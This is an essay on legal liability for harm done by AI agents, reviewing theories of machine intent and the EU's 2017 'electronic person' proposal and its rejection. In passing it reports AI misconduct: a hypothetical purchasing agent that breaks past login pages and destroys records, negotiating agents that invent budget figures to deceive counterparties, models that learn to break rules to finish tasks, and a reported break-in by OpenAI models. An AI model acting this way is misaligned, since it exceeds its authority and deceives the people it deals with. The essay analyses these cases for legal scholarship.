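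Another part of the majority's reasoning applies better to AI agents. The majority also counted knowledge that someone gains after the programming, up to the moment of the contract, and treated foreseeing the type of mistake as enough. By analogy, a wholesaler that sees in its logs that its AI agent gets round login pages, and leaves it running, knows what the agent is doing.

Mance's test works whether a person or a machine wrote the program, so it suits AI agents well when a court is deciding whether to undo a contract. It would be dangerous in criminal law, because courts would convict people for what they would have thought if they had been watching.

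### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should stop looking for intentions that AI programs do not have. They propose that courts instead presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it. That duty of care could apply even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose.

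They think the law requires proof of an actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness of how threatening his words were, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no such fear and no freedom to lose.

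Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a politician. In American law, a public figure can win a defamation case only if the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A chatbot has no knowledge in this sense, so the politician might never win. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering what it writes, and would hold them liable if they did not. A user who publishes the false claim can also be liable.

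Designers have freedoms too, and a developer that risks a lawsuit over every false sentence may stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all. This is a serious objection to liability for speech, but it hardly applies to break-ins.

For a break-in, the two substitutes can lead to different results. A careful deployer owes nothing if the claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care, but pays in full if a court presumes that the AI agent meant to break in and holds the deployer liable as its principal. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". That favours making the deployer pay wherever an employer would have had to pay for the same act by an employee.

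### The reasonable machine

The American law professor Ryan Abbott would judge the machine's act directly. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) he argues that when a machine does a job that people used to do, courts should compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The victim would have to prove that the machine fell short of that standard, but not that its design was flawed. The machine's supplier would pay, and the machine would not become a legal person. Once machines are safer than people, Abbott would use them as the standard for humans as well. A driver who hit a child might then be negligent because a self-driving car would have braked in time.

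Abbott intends this rule to be gentler than strict product liability, because he wants companies to automate wherever it would prevent accidents. His critics can fairly reply that it encourages automation at victims' expense. If a machine injures someone in a way that no reasonable person could have avoided, strict liability might compensate the victim, but Abbott's rule would not.

The comparison with a human can also solve the problem of intent. A court can ask what a person who did the same thing as the AI agent would have known. Someone who gets round a login page, for example, obviously knows that he has no permission. A 2025 Rhode Island bill takes this approach (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Law-Following AI*). It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort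 or a crime when "undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". California and New York use similar wording in their laws on advanced AI, but only to describe risks such as extortion or theft by a model (Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*).

### Gervais and Nay's factors

Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI system's act as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. They list five factors:

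- how far the system chooses its own methods without human control
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting is, for example in healthcare or with children

The evidence for the first two factors comes from experiments. In fifty trials, AI agents faced one failure after another and never drifted from their goal, even when they gave up. In a hundred simulated negotiations, AI agents invented budget ceilings and costs to get better terms, although their prompts did not suggest these tactics. An AI programming tool, Claude Code, built and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance, so the results need checking. Still, the second experiment bears directly on fraud. If a buyer's AI agent lies about its budget, a court could use the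 factors to treat the lie as deliberate and attribute it to the buyer.

The responsible humans always pay, whether they built, deployed or used the system. Gervais and Nay convincingly answer the objection that they are creating legal persons under another name by pointing out that a finding of intent in tort does not carry over to criminal law.

A better objection is that not all five factors are evidence of intent. A system's persistence is evidence that it was pursuing something. Its opacity and the riskiness of the setting are reasons to hold someone liable, but not evidence that the act was deliberate. A court that relied on them could impose something close to strict liability while calling it intent. Even persistence shows only what the system was aiming at, and much of the damage AI agents do is a side effect of pursuing something else.

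### Operational Agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that claimants use three kinds of evidence about the AI system to identify which humans were at fault.

The goals that developers trained into a system indicate what they intended. If they rewarded it for evading copyright protection, they probably meant it to infringe. If they told it to maximise user engagement regardless of the consequences, they may only have been reckless or negligent. The system's own predictions indicate what its developers could foresee, so a company whose system logged an action as risky cannot claim that the result was unforeseeable. The safety features show how much care the developers took, which a court can assess with Learned Hand's formula. A diagram of who influenced what then helps the court divide the loss among the developer, any company that adapted the model, the deployer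 and the user.

This would be useful in a trial because lawyers would know which records to demand, but it works less well for the hardest cases. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the encoded will of its creators, but the creators often neither rewarded nor wanted an unexpected act. If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks, the model may learn to break rules to finish them. The developer could have been careless, but that does not show that it wanted the rules broken.

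Mukherjee and Chang would also count risks described in the training data as risks the developer knew about. Those data describe almost every crime, so a developer would count as having foreseen nearly all of them.

Companies might also respond by recording fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang partly answer this with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few other owners supplied radios. A developer should likewise be liable for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

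### Law-Following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design the agents to comply. They call such an agent a "legal actor", which has duties and can have acts attributed to it by law, but needs no rights. They see no logical obstacle to duties without rights, since a baby has rights and hardly any duties. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

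They do not think the lack of a human mind is a serious obstacle either. An intention may consist largely of a plan, or a disposition to do what furthers some goal, and an AI agent can have that.

But a legal duty may mean little if its bearer cannot pay. A court could order the wholesaler's AI agent to pay €300,000, and the shop would get nothing. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for precedents in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that the heirs have not yet accepted can owe tax, but unlike the agent, it can pay, because it contains the dead person's assets.

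O'Keefe and colleagues see the duty mainly as a rule for designers. If an AI agent breaks the law, the people who built or directed it may have failed in their own duty to make it law-abiding. The rule could be most valuable in government, where immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits. A private victim benefits only if the law also makes someone with money pay for the breach.

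Developers may not be able to build such AI agents reliably. By February 2025, OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with the law, but the following year its models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during a test for which OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule works in normal use. Anthropic's cases from October 2026 are more worrying because they also covered the company's internal use of Claude.

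### Punishing an AI agent

In 2014 a group of artists in Switzerland gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods from an illegal online market. Its purchases included ecstasy pills. The authorities seized the exhibited purchases, later returned everything except the pills, and charged nobody.

Abbott and the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch discuss such cases in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that punishing an AI system could make some sense, since a conviction might express public condemnation and the law already punishes companies, which cannot suffer either. But they conclude that the drawbacks would be too great, partly because a criminal trial would probably require the system to have some form of legal personality. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with civil liability.

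Gervais and Nay also oppose prosecuting AI systems and would focus on people who deploy them recklessly. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even without foreseeing the exact harm. Under the rule of wilful blindness, someone who deliberately avoids testing an AI agent could count as knowing what the tests would have shown. Legislatures could also make it a crime to deploy an AI agent dangerously, even if no harm follows, though Gervais and Nay accept that a badly drafted offence would discourage useful work.

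Existing hacking laws leave less room for this. In Britain, a defendant can be convicted for being reckless about damaging a computer, but only if they knew that the access was unauthorised.

### The break-in at the web shop

A human buyer would be liable for the break-in, so the AI agent fails Abbott's test and its supplier would pay. This would help the shop a lot, because the shop has no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

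Under Gervais and Nay's factors, the entry looks intentional, especially if the logs show that the AI agent tried several ways in. Destroying the records does not look intentional, since it did nothing to help find a price. But the shop may not need to prove that the AI agent meant to destroy them. In American law, for instance, a trespasser on land is generally liable for the damage he does there, even by accident, and a court could apply the same rule to a computer system. The wholesaler, as the principal, would then owe the €300,000. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent could lead to the same result.

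Under Operational Agency, the shop would have to show what the humans did wrong. If the developer had seen the model bypass login pages and the wholesaler had given it unrestricted internet access, a court could divide the loss between them. If both had taken every reasonable precaution, the shop would bear the loss.

Whether a careful business should pay for the harm anyway is a policy choice that a theory of machine intent cannot settle. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper would choose between fault and strict liability based on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). An opaque AI agent that works unsupervised on other companies' websites seems a good candidate for strict liability.

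A prosecutor would probably have no case against anyone at the wholesaler. That could change if the IT manager had left the AI agent running over the weekend after reading in the logs on Friday that it had broken into another shop.

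## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

Under all the rules discussed so far, the web shop needs a human or a company to sue, and if nobody was careless, it may have to bear the €300,000 loss itself. In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether a machine might one day pay for the damage it causes, as an "electronic person". This was one of six options in the resolution, which also covered driverless cars, drones, care robots and jobs.

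### From the first draft to the vote

In January 2015 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and AI raise. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was in charge of the text. On 31 May 2016, Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, suggested a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The only obligation she named was to make good any damage they caused, and she did not name any of the rights.

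Six other committees gave their opinions, and members tabled 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. The Legal Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version put before the full Parliament, no longer mentioned rights for electronic persons. It kept their duty to pay for damage, and the committee had added that any such status would come "in the long run".

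Two liberal members opposed the idea of electronic persons in the debate on 15 February, which is transcribed in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Dita Charanzová urged her colleagues to reject it because thinking of robots as humans was "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas objected to both electronic persons and strict liability, arguing that if the law shifts "all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers", the people who use robots will not be active and empowered.

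The full Parliament nevertheless left the wording on electronic persons unchanged. It cut passages about taxing robots' work and about a general basic income, and an option to help consumers claim compensation collectively. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017). Insurance Journal (2017) quotes her telling reporters that her colleagues had refused to consider the possible harm to the job market. She did not complain in those remarks about the passages on liability. Those passages were contentious too. The European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list separate roll-call votes on four of the recitals about robots' autonomy, legal nature and liability, and all four stayed in the text.

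Parliament has published two different results for the final vote. Its press release from that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and most news reports repeat those numbers. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in Parliament's online database of legislative files, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. On either count, the resolution passed by more than three to one.

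### A request to the Commission

The resolution was not legally binding. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask it for a proposal. The Commission can refuse as long as it gives its reasons (EU Reporter, 2017). Parliament asked for a directive on civil law rules for robots, covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that includes today's AI agents.

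The Commission never proposed electronic persons. If it had, Parliament and the national governments would still have had to adopt the directive, and each member state would have had to write it into national law. No court could apply the resolution, and it gave no robot a new status.

### Why Parliament thought existing law would fail

Parliament gave its reasons in lettered recitals at the start of the text. Recitals Z to AI, on liability, begin with robots' ability to learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions". Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. It called this autonomy purely technological, so it was not claiming that robots have a will of their own.

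Parliament argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. It therefore questioned whether the ordinary liability rules are enough, and whether robots fit any existing legal category. The existing rules work if a victim can trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But if a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify anyone who has to pay compensation. Parliament also thought the 1985 rules on defective products were inadequate, because the victim has to prove a defect, and a robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways that nobody can foresee.

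This is close to Matthias's responsibility gap and has the same weakness, because it does not apply to strict liability. In the recital before the one on product liability, Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could also be strictly liable for what a robot does. Later in the resolution, it noted that a strict liability claim requires only proof of the damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Once the law makes the owner strictly liable, the robot's autonomy does not prevent the victim from claiming.

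In her first draft, Delvaux made this argument more carefully. She wrote that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable if, for example, the law classed the robot as a dangerous object or product liability covered it. The committee removed that condition. Some robots would fall outside every existing strict liability rule, and their victims would have to prove that someone was careless. This gap existed in 2017 and is still the web shop's main difficulty. It is a good reason to extend strict liability to more robots, but it does not show that the robots themselves should be liable.

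Parliament also overstated the problem in two places. It wrote that the 1985 Directive covered only "manufacturing defects", but the Directive also covered badly designed products. It also wrote that machines that choose their business partners, negotiate and conclude contracts make the traditional rules "inapplicable", but courts had applied those rules to automated contracts for decades, as in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*.

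### Full damages, except for property

In paragraph 52, Parliament asked that the future law not restrict the type or amount of damages, or the form of compensation, solely because a machine caused the harm. This was to apply whichever solution the Commission chose.

Paragraph 52 leaves out damage to property, so the Commission could have proposed a cap on property claims. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would keep her full claim, while the owner of a shop window that it broke might not. A law based on the paragraph would also give the web shop in the purchasing case an odd incentive to argue that its records are not property, whereas in California it would argue that they are.

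### Strict liability or risk management

Delvaux originally wanted strict liability "as a rule". In the adopted text, Parliament instead asked the Commission to study whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach", which would focus on the person who can minimise the risks and deal with the consequences, rather than the person who was careless.

Strict liability and risk management can be combined, because the first determines what the victim has to prove and the second determines whom the victim can sue. A legislature could make the person best able to manage the risk strictly liable. In the purchasing case, that person might be the developer, who can change the model's behaviour, or the wholesaler, who can restrict what the AI agent can access. Parliament did not explain how to choose when two companies each control part of the risk.

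### The trainer's share

Once it is clear which people are ultimately responsible, paragraph 56 would divide liability among them according to how much instruction they gave the robot and how autonomous it is. The trainer's share should grow with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training.

On this point, the committee had reversed part of Delvaux's first draft. The draft proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be, although a long "education" would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". People would then have paid less as robots became more capable, and someone or something else would have had to pay the rest. A robot with its own fund would have been an obvious candidate. Under the adopted rule, the trainer pays more as the robot becomes more capable, which removes much of the need for an electronic person. The committee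 added that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The adopted rule is sensible but hard to apply to current AI agents. Parliament wanted courts to distinguish between the skills a robot acquires through training and those it learns by itself. But a developer trains a model by letting it learn, and it learns some behaviour that no one at the company intended to teach. The developer of the purchasing agent could argue that it taught the model to finish tasks, and that the model learned by itself to get round login pages. If a court accepted this, the developer's share of liability would shrink for the kind of act that victims most need someone to answer for. If the wholesaler had trained the model further on its own purchasing records, it might also be hard to identify the trainer.

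### The six options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions, and gave six examples.

The first is compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners do. Parliament noted that car insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, and wanted robot insurance to account for everyone in the chain who might be responsible. That could spare a victim from having to find out whether the developer or the deployer made the mistake.

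The second option is a compensation fund. Parliament wanted it to pay when no insurance covered the damage, as similar funds do for victims of uninsured drivers. The adopted sentence is incomplete. It describes a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation, without adding what else the fund would do. In Delvaux's draft, the fund would also have carried out financial operations "in the interests of the robot", such as investing money and receiving donations or payments for the robot's services. The committee deleted that part but left "not only" in place. The deletion matters because a robot could in effect have earned money under the draft, whereas in the adopted text the only money that clearly goes into the fund comes from people's contributions.

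Under the third option, manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would have limited liability if they contributed to the fund or jointly took out insurance. Parliament did not specify the limit. The draft would have capped claims for property damage at the amount in the fund, but not claims for other damage, such as injuries.

The fourth option covers whether to have one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category, and whether contributors would pay once, when the robot goes on sale, or regularly throughout its life. A general fund would spread a large loss more widely, but careful developers would pay for the accidents of careless ones unless contributions reflected each robot's record.

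The fifth is a public register. Each robot would have a number linking it to its fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up the type of fund, the limit on claims for property damage, and the names and roles of the contributors. In the purchasing case, this could help the web shop trace the AI agent that broke in, but only if the agent had left its number.

The last option Parliament listed was electronic personality, which would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that the status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently.

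### How the options could fit together

If the Commission had combined these options, the result would have been rather like a small company. Like a company, a robot could have had a registration number, a fund to pay claims and contributors who would lose no more than they put in. Electronic personality would have allowed claimants to sue the robot itself, as creditors can sue a company. The arrangement also resembles the Roman peculium, except that the peculium legally belonged to the slave's owner.

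Suppose the AI agent in the purchasing case had been an electronic person with a fund of €100,000 that the wholesaler and the developer had both paid into. Suppose also that the law capped property claims at the value of the fund, as in Delvaux's draft, and that the destroyed records and files counted as property. The shop claims €300,000 and its customer €2,000. If they shared the fund in proportion to their losses, the shop would get roughly €99,300 and the customer roughly €660, or about 33 cents for each euro lost.

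The shop might benefit from this, since today it could get nothing if everyone was careful. The customer would be worse off, because under the new Product Liability Directive he can claim the full €2,000 from the manufacturer of a defective AI agent. The supplier could also be worse off. Today the wholesaler almost certainly owes it €60,000 for the goods, but if the AI agent had made the contract in its own name, the supplier might also have had to claim against the fund.

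The effect of the proposal therefore depends on whether the electronic person pays in addition to the humans behind it or instead of them. Paying in addition gives victims another source of money, while paying instead means the fund mainly protects the businesses that contribute to it. Whether those businesses would still take enough care is a separate problem. Parliament did not choose between the two, and the option of limited liability for contributors creates a real risk that the electronic person would pay instead of them.

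The other five options do not depend on the sixth, electronic personality. Cars, for example, are property, yet they have registration numbers, compulsory insurance and, in many countries, a fund for the victims of uninsured drivers. Those measures are most of what is needed to compensate victims, and electronic personality adds fairly little.

### What the news coverage missed

Journalists focused on the more dramatic parts of the proposal. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists headlines including Politico's "MEPs fear the rise of the robots" and EurActiv's report that members wanted "free cash" to deal with "job-killer robots". Genethique, a French bioethics website, published *European Parliament* under a headline about whether to make robots "the equals of men".

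Nobody had proposed giving robots human rights. Delvaux opened the debate by telling members that robots are not human beings and that there was no question of treating them as such. Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right, said this was the only point on which the report was prescriptive. The sixth option includes a duty to pay but no rights. In practice, an electronic person would need a few legal capacities, such as holding money and defending itself in court. Companies have these capacities too, and the capacities do not amount to human rights.

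Parliament only asked the Commission to study the idea of electronic persons, though many reports gave the impression that it wanted to create them. The annex to the resolution shows how low a priority the idea was. It sets out what Parliament wanted in the directive, including a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a fund for uninsured damage, but does not mention electronic personality.

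Delvaux and her colleagues were partly to blame for the confusion. Their first recital is about Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem, and the first draft referred to the possibility of robots becoming "self-aware". Critics also had good reason to take the sixth option seriously, even though it was only a subject for study, because lawmakers sometimes adopt the ideas they ask officials to examine.

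### Robots with and without bodies

The sixth option probably would not have covered the AI agent in the purchasing case. Parliament asked the Commission to define smart robots by taking several characteristics into account. A smart robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapts its behaviour to that environment, and is not biologically alive. It also has "at least a minor physical support". The ability to learn is optional, which is strange because Parliament's case for new rules relied heavily on robots that learn.

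The purchasing agent exchanges data and adapts, but it has no body. The requirement of a minor physical support is more naturally read as referring to machines that move around in the physical world, which is what most people meant by robots in 2017. A lawyer could argue that the server the agent runs on is a minor physical support, but all software runs on some machine, so the requirement would then exclude no software.

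Other parts of the resolution suggest a wider scope. The annex refers to the liability "of robots and of artificial intelligence", and the recital on machines that choose business partners and negotiate contracts describes a purchasing agent better than any robot of the time. But the sixth option mentions only robots, and the definition, read literally, fits a robot lawnmower better than an AI agent that negotiates with suppliers.

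## Why was electronic personality rejected, and what did the EU do instead?

Before Parliament voted on electronic personality, some opponents found it absurd to call a machine a person, while others worried that victims would end up with less money. The second objection now looks much stronger. The EU then tried for several years to make it easier to claim compensation from the people who build and operate AI systems, but the Commission withdrew its proposal on AI and fault liability in 2025.

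### Nevejans's study for Parliament

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois, to examine Delvaux's first draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

Her main argument starts from companies, which can act in law only because human beings represent them. If a human represented the robot in the same way, the electronic person would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If no human did, the robot would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own.

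The first half of the dilemma would also count against companies, which are fictions with humans behind them but are useful because they keep some assets separate from their owners' money. The second half assumes that a legal person must be able to run its own affairs, but newborn babies and the Whanganui River are legal persons and can't do so.

Nevejans also asked what rights an electronic person would have, and whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. These were fair questions about Delvaux's first draft, but the adopted text no longer mentioned rights. A robot could have a duty to pay damages without having a right to holidays, as a ship can.

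Her practical objection is stronger. A claim against a robot is worth only as much as the money available to pay it, and she thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would pay victims far more reliably. She wanted to hold the producer liable for design flaws, and the owner or user liable for damage the robot does in use or while it is still learning. She also wanted lawmakers to stop using the phrase "robots' liability" because it implies that the robot might owe something.

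### The warning about moral hazard

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other groups and advises the EU's institutions, debated an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced beforehand that members would disagree about legal personality for robots. The opinion opposed giving robots that status. Catelijne Muller, who wrote it, wanted machines to "remain machines" under human control, according to the EESC's press release *Artificial Intelligence*.

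The committee's main reason was moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the consequences of their risks. In a later position paper, the EESC (2019) repeated that legal personality would undermine liability law's preventive effect, and that this danger affects both AI developers and users.

Suppose a developer can spend €50,000 on a test that reduces the chance of a €1 million loss from 10% to 2%. If the developer has to pay for the loss, the test saves it €80,000 on average, so it runs the test. If only the robot is liable and the developer has put €100,000 into the robot's fund, the test saves the developer just €8,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to run the test.

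The argument depends on the robot paying instead of the developer. If the victim can still sue the developer for whatever the robot can't pay, the developer still has a reason to prevent harm. Parliament had not settled whether victims could do this, so the committee was right to worry.

The opinion was less convincing about companies. It called the comparison with limited liability misplaced, on the ground that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. But shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and directors answer only for their own wrongs. When a small company goes bankrupt, there may be nobody who has to pay its victims.

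### The open letter of 2018

In early 2018, the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include electronic persons. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign a letter she had written to prevent this, which already had more than 100 signatures. It had about 156 when the press picked up the story in April, and 162 by 13 April. UP' Magazine later counted 220, and one signatory, writing in the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), put the total at 257 on 8 June.

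The signatories included AI and robotics researchers, industry leaders, politicians, and specialists in law, ethics and health, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* reported that they wanted European rules on robots but described an electronic person as "nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

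Their first objection was technical. Parliament had assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for a self-learning robot, and the signatories thought this overestimated even the best robots of the time. Their view of what machines could do is now out of date, but their conclusion has held up, since even the Hugging Face break-in could be traced to OpenAI.

The signatories argued that none of three existing legal models suited robots. If the law treated a robot like a natural person, the robot would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, and these would conflict with the rights of actual humans. A robot could not be treated like a company, in their view, because humans represent and direct a company and nobody does this for a robot. Nor could it be treated like a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, because trusts are complicated, would still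 need a human trustee in the last resort, and would not solve the liability problem.

The argument about human rights is correct but does not apply to the text that Parliament adopted. The other two arguments are hard to reconcile. The signatories rejected the company model because a robot has no human behind it, and the trust model partly because it would require one. A legislature could require every electronic person to have a human representative. But it would then have to explain why the victim should not sue the representative, or whoever profits from the robot, and that is a much better objection than the lack of a suitable model.

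The blog post also reports that, at a seminar in Utrecht, the lawyer Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU has the power to create legal persons at all. The EU can harmonise national laws to help the internal market work, but creating a new kind of person goes beyond harmonising. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that a new European form of cooperative society needed a different legal basis, which requires every national government to agree. Electronic persons created directly by EU law would probably have needed the same unanimous agreement.

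### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered on 13 April 2018 that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she complained the experts had read only part of her report, although some of them seemed to have contributed to the work behind it. She personally preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

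She was right about the adopted text, though her first draft had been more enthusiastic. The Commission published its strategy on 25 April without proposing electronic persons.

### A shield and an empty right

Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most careful case against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). Unlike Nevejans, they accepted that personality is a legal fiction, which a legislature can grant to almost anything, in whole or in part. In their view, whether to grant it depends on the interests of the people the legal system serves.

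Bryson and her colleagues expected electronic personality to hurt victims in two ways. First, a business could shield itself from liability by having a robot sign risky contracts or do dangerous work, then directing victims to the robot. Second, the victims' claim against the robot could be worthless, since a robot may own nothing and a court has no penalty that would deter it. They also warned that some people will try to exploit the idea if lawmakers appear open to it.

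Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not sue the governments behind it. The governments eventually paid part of the debt in a settlement, without a court order.

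### Objections that also apply to companies

Several of the objections to electronic personality, if accepted, would also rule out legal personality for companies. A company has no consciousness, feelings or morals. Its owners can use it to avoid liability, and its creditors can be left with claims it cannot pay. Legislatures accept these drawbacks because companies let strangers pool their savings, and try to limit the harm with rules on accounts, insolvency and directors' duties. In extreme cases, courts disregard the company's separate personality and hold its owners liable.

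So the danger of a liability shield does not rule out electronic persons on its own, but their supporters have to show a comparable benefit. This is difficult because a business that wants to limit its losses from a robot can already set up a company to own the robot.

The objections about dignity, pay, citizenship and holidays apply only to robots with full or nearly full rights. Nevejans's fear that the word "person" would blur the line between humans and machines has some force even against a more limited status. Companies have been legal persons for centuries without anyone confusing them with humans, but companies don't talk, and many people already treat chatbots as friends. A plainer name for the status would reduce this risk.

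Even a badly run company has managers who can lose their jobs, their reputations or sometimes their freedom. An electronic person run by an AI agent would have no such managers, which supports the critics. Only the humans who paid into its fund would have a reason to be careful, as with a digital peculium.

### The Expert Group on personality

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would treat some machines like employees under its rule on autonomous helpers, but it concluded in its 2019 report that electronic personality is unnecessary for liability. It reasoned that the law can and should attribute the harm to existing persons or organisations. If the law fails to reach the right person, the group preferred to change the rules for humans and companies.

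The experts also noted that an electronic person without assets would be no use to victims. They imagined a self-driving car that was itself liable for accidents. Someone would have to insure the car or give it money. If the insurance or money covered less than victims receive today, victims would try to sue whoever profits from the car. If it covered the same amount, making the car a person would be a formality.

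This almost completely answers the 2017 proposal, but it leaves out one possible benefit, which is that the victim would know whom to sue.

### Strict liability for the operator

The group recommended strict liability for the operator instead of electronic personality. The operator is the person who controls the risk of the technology and benefits from its use. The group avoided the words "owner" and "user" because the person who switches a machine on may have little control over what it does next.

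A technology can have two operators. The frontend operator decides when and why to use it. The backend operator continuously shapes how it works, for example by supplying updates, maps or cloud services. If a woman takes her self-driving car to the shops, she is the frontend operator and the company that maintains its software is the backend operator. The group would make whichever operator has more control strictly liable. That operator could then reclaim money from others who contributed to the risk.

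For AI agents, this often means the developer, which can change the behaviour of every copy. The group realised that disputes over control would cause uncertainty, so it wanted legislatures to name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, it suggested naming the company that runs the system and enters the car in a national register.

But the experts would not have applied this rule to the purchasing agent, because they limited it to technology that is typically used around other people and can cause them significant harm. They were thinking mainly of vehicles, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. If a robot carrying heavy parts left its factory and hit a passer-by, the factory would pay, even if nobody had been careless. A surgical robot would not qualify, because it stays in one place and endangers few people. Software has no weight or speed but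 can enter thousands of companies' systems in an afternoon, so the test does not cover one of the main dangers of AI agents.

### Was personality excluded too absolutely?

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that machines are things, that there is no reason to treat them as persons for their own sake, and that most applications don't need legal personality. But they object to excluding it altogether, since it might be useful for particular kinds of technology, as it is for companies.

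In their version, the law would require the machine to be registered, to publish certain information and to hold a minimum amount of capital, possibly with insurance. The businesses that built and ran it could hold shares in it, receiving its profits and bearing its losses in proportion. Its earnings would add to the money available for claims. A victim would sue only the machine, and the shareholders would settle among themselves who was to blame.

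Their criticism of operator liability best shows the value of a single defendant. After a crash, a victim might have claims against the car's producer, a backend operator, the owner and the driver. Adding operators to the list makes the case more expensive. The victim may end up suing the weakest defendant, such as the owner, and small claims may never reach a court.

Bertolini and Episcopo are right about the problem, but personality is not the only solution. The Expert Group's register for self-driving cars would also give victims a single defendant, a company with its own assets. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves conclude that strict liability should generally fall on one clearly identified party who controls the risk and benefits from it. An electronic person might be justified where so many businesses share control that no single one is the obvious party to hold liable.

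### Parliament's resolution of 2020

On 20 October 2020, Parliament abandoned its own idea of electronic personality. It voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a resolution by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, which stated that AI systems do not need legal personality. Members reasoned that the harm these systems do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

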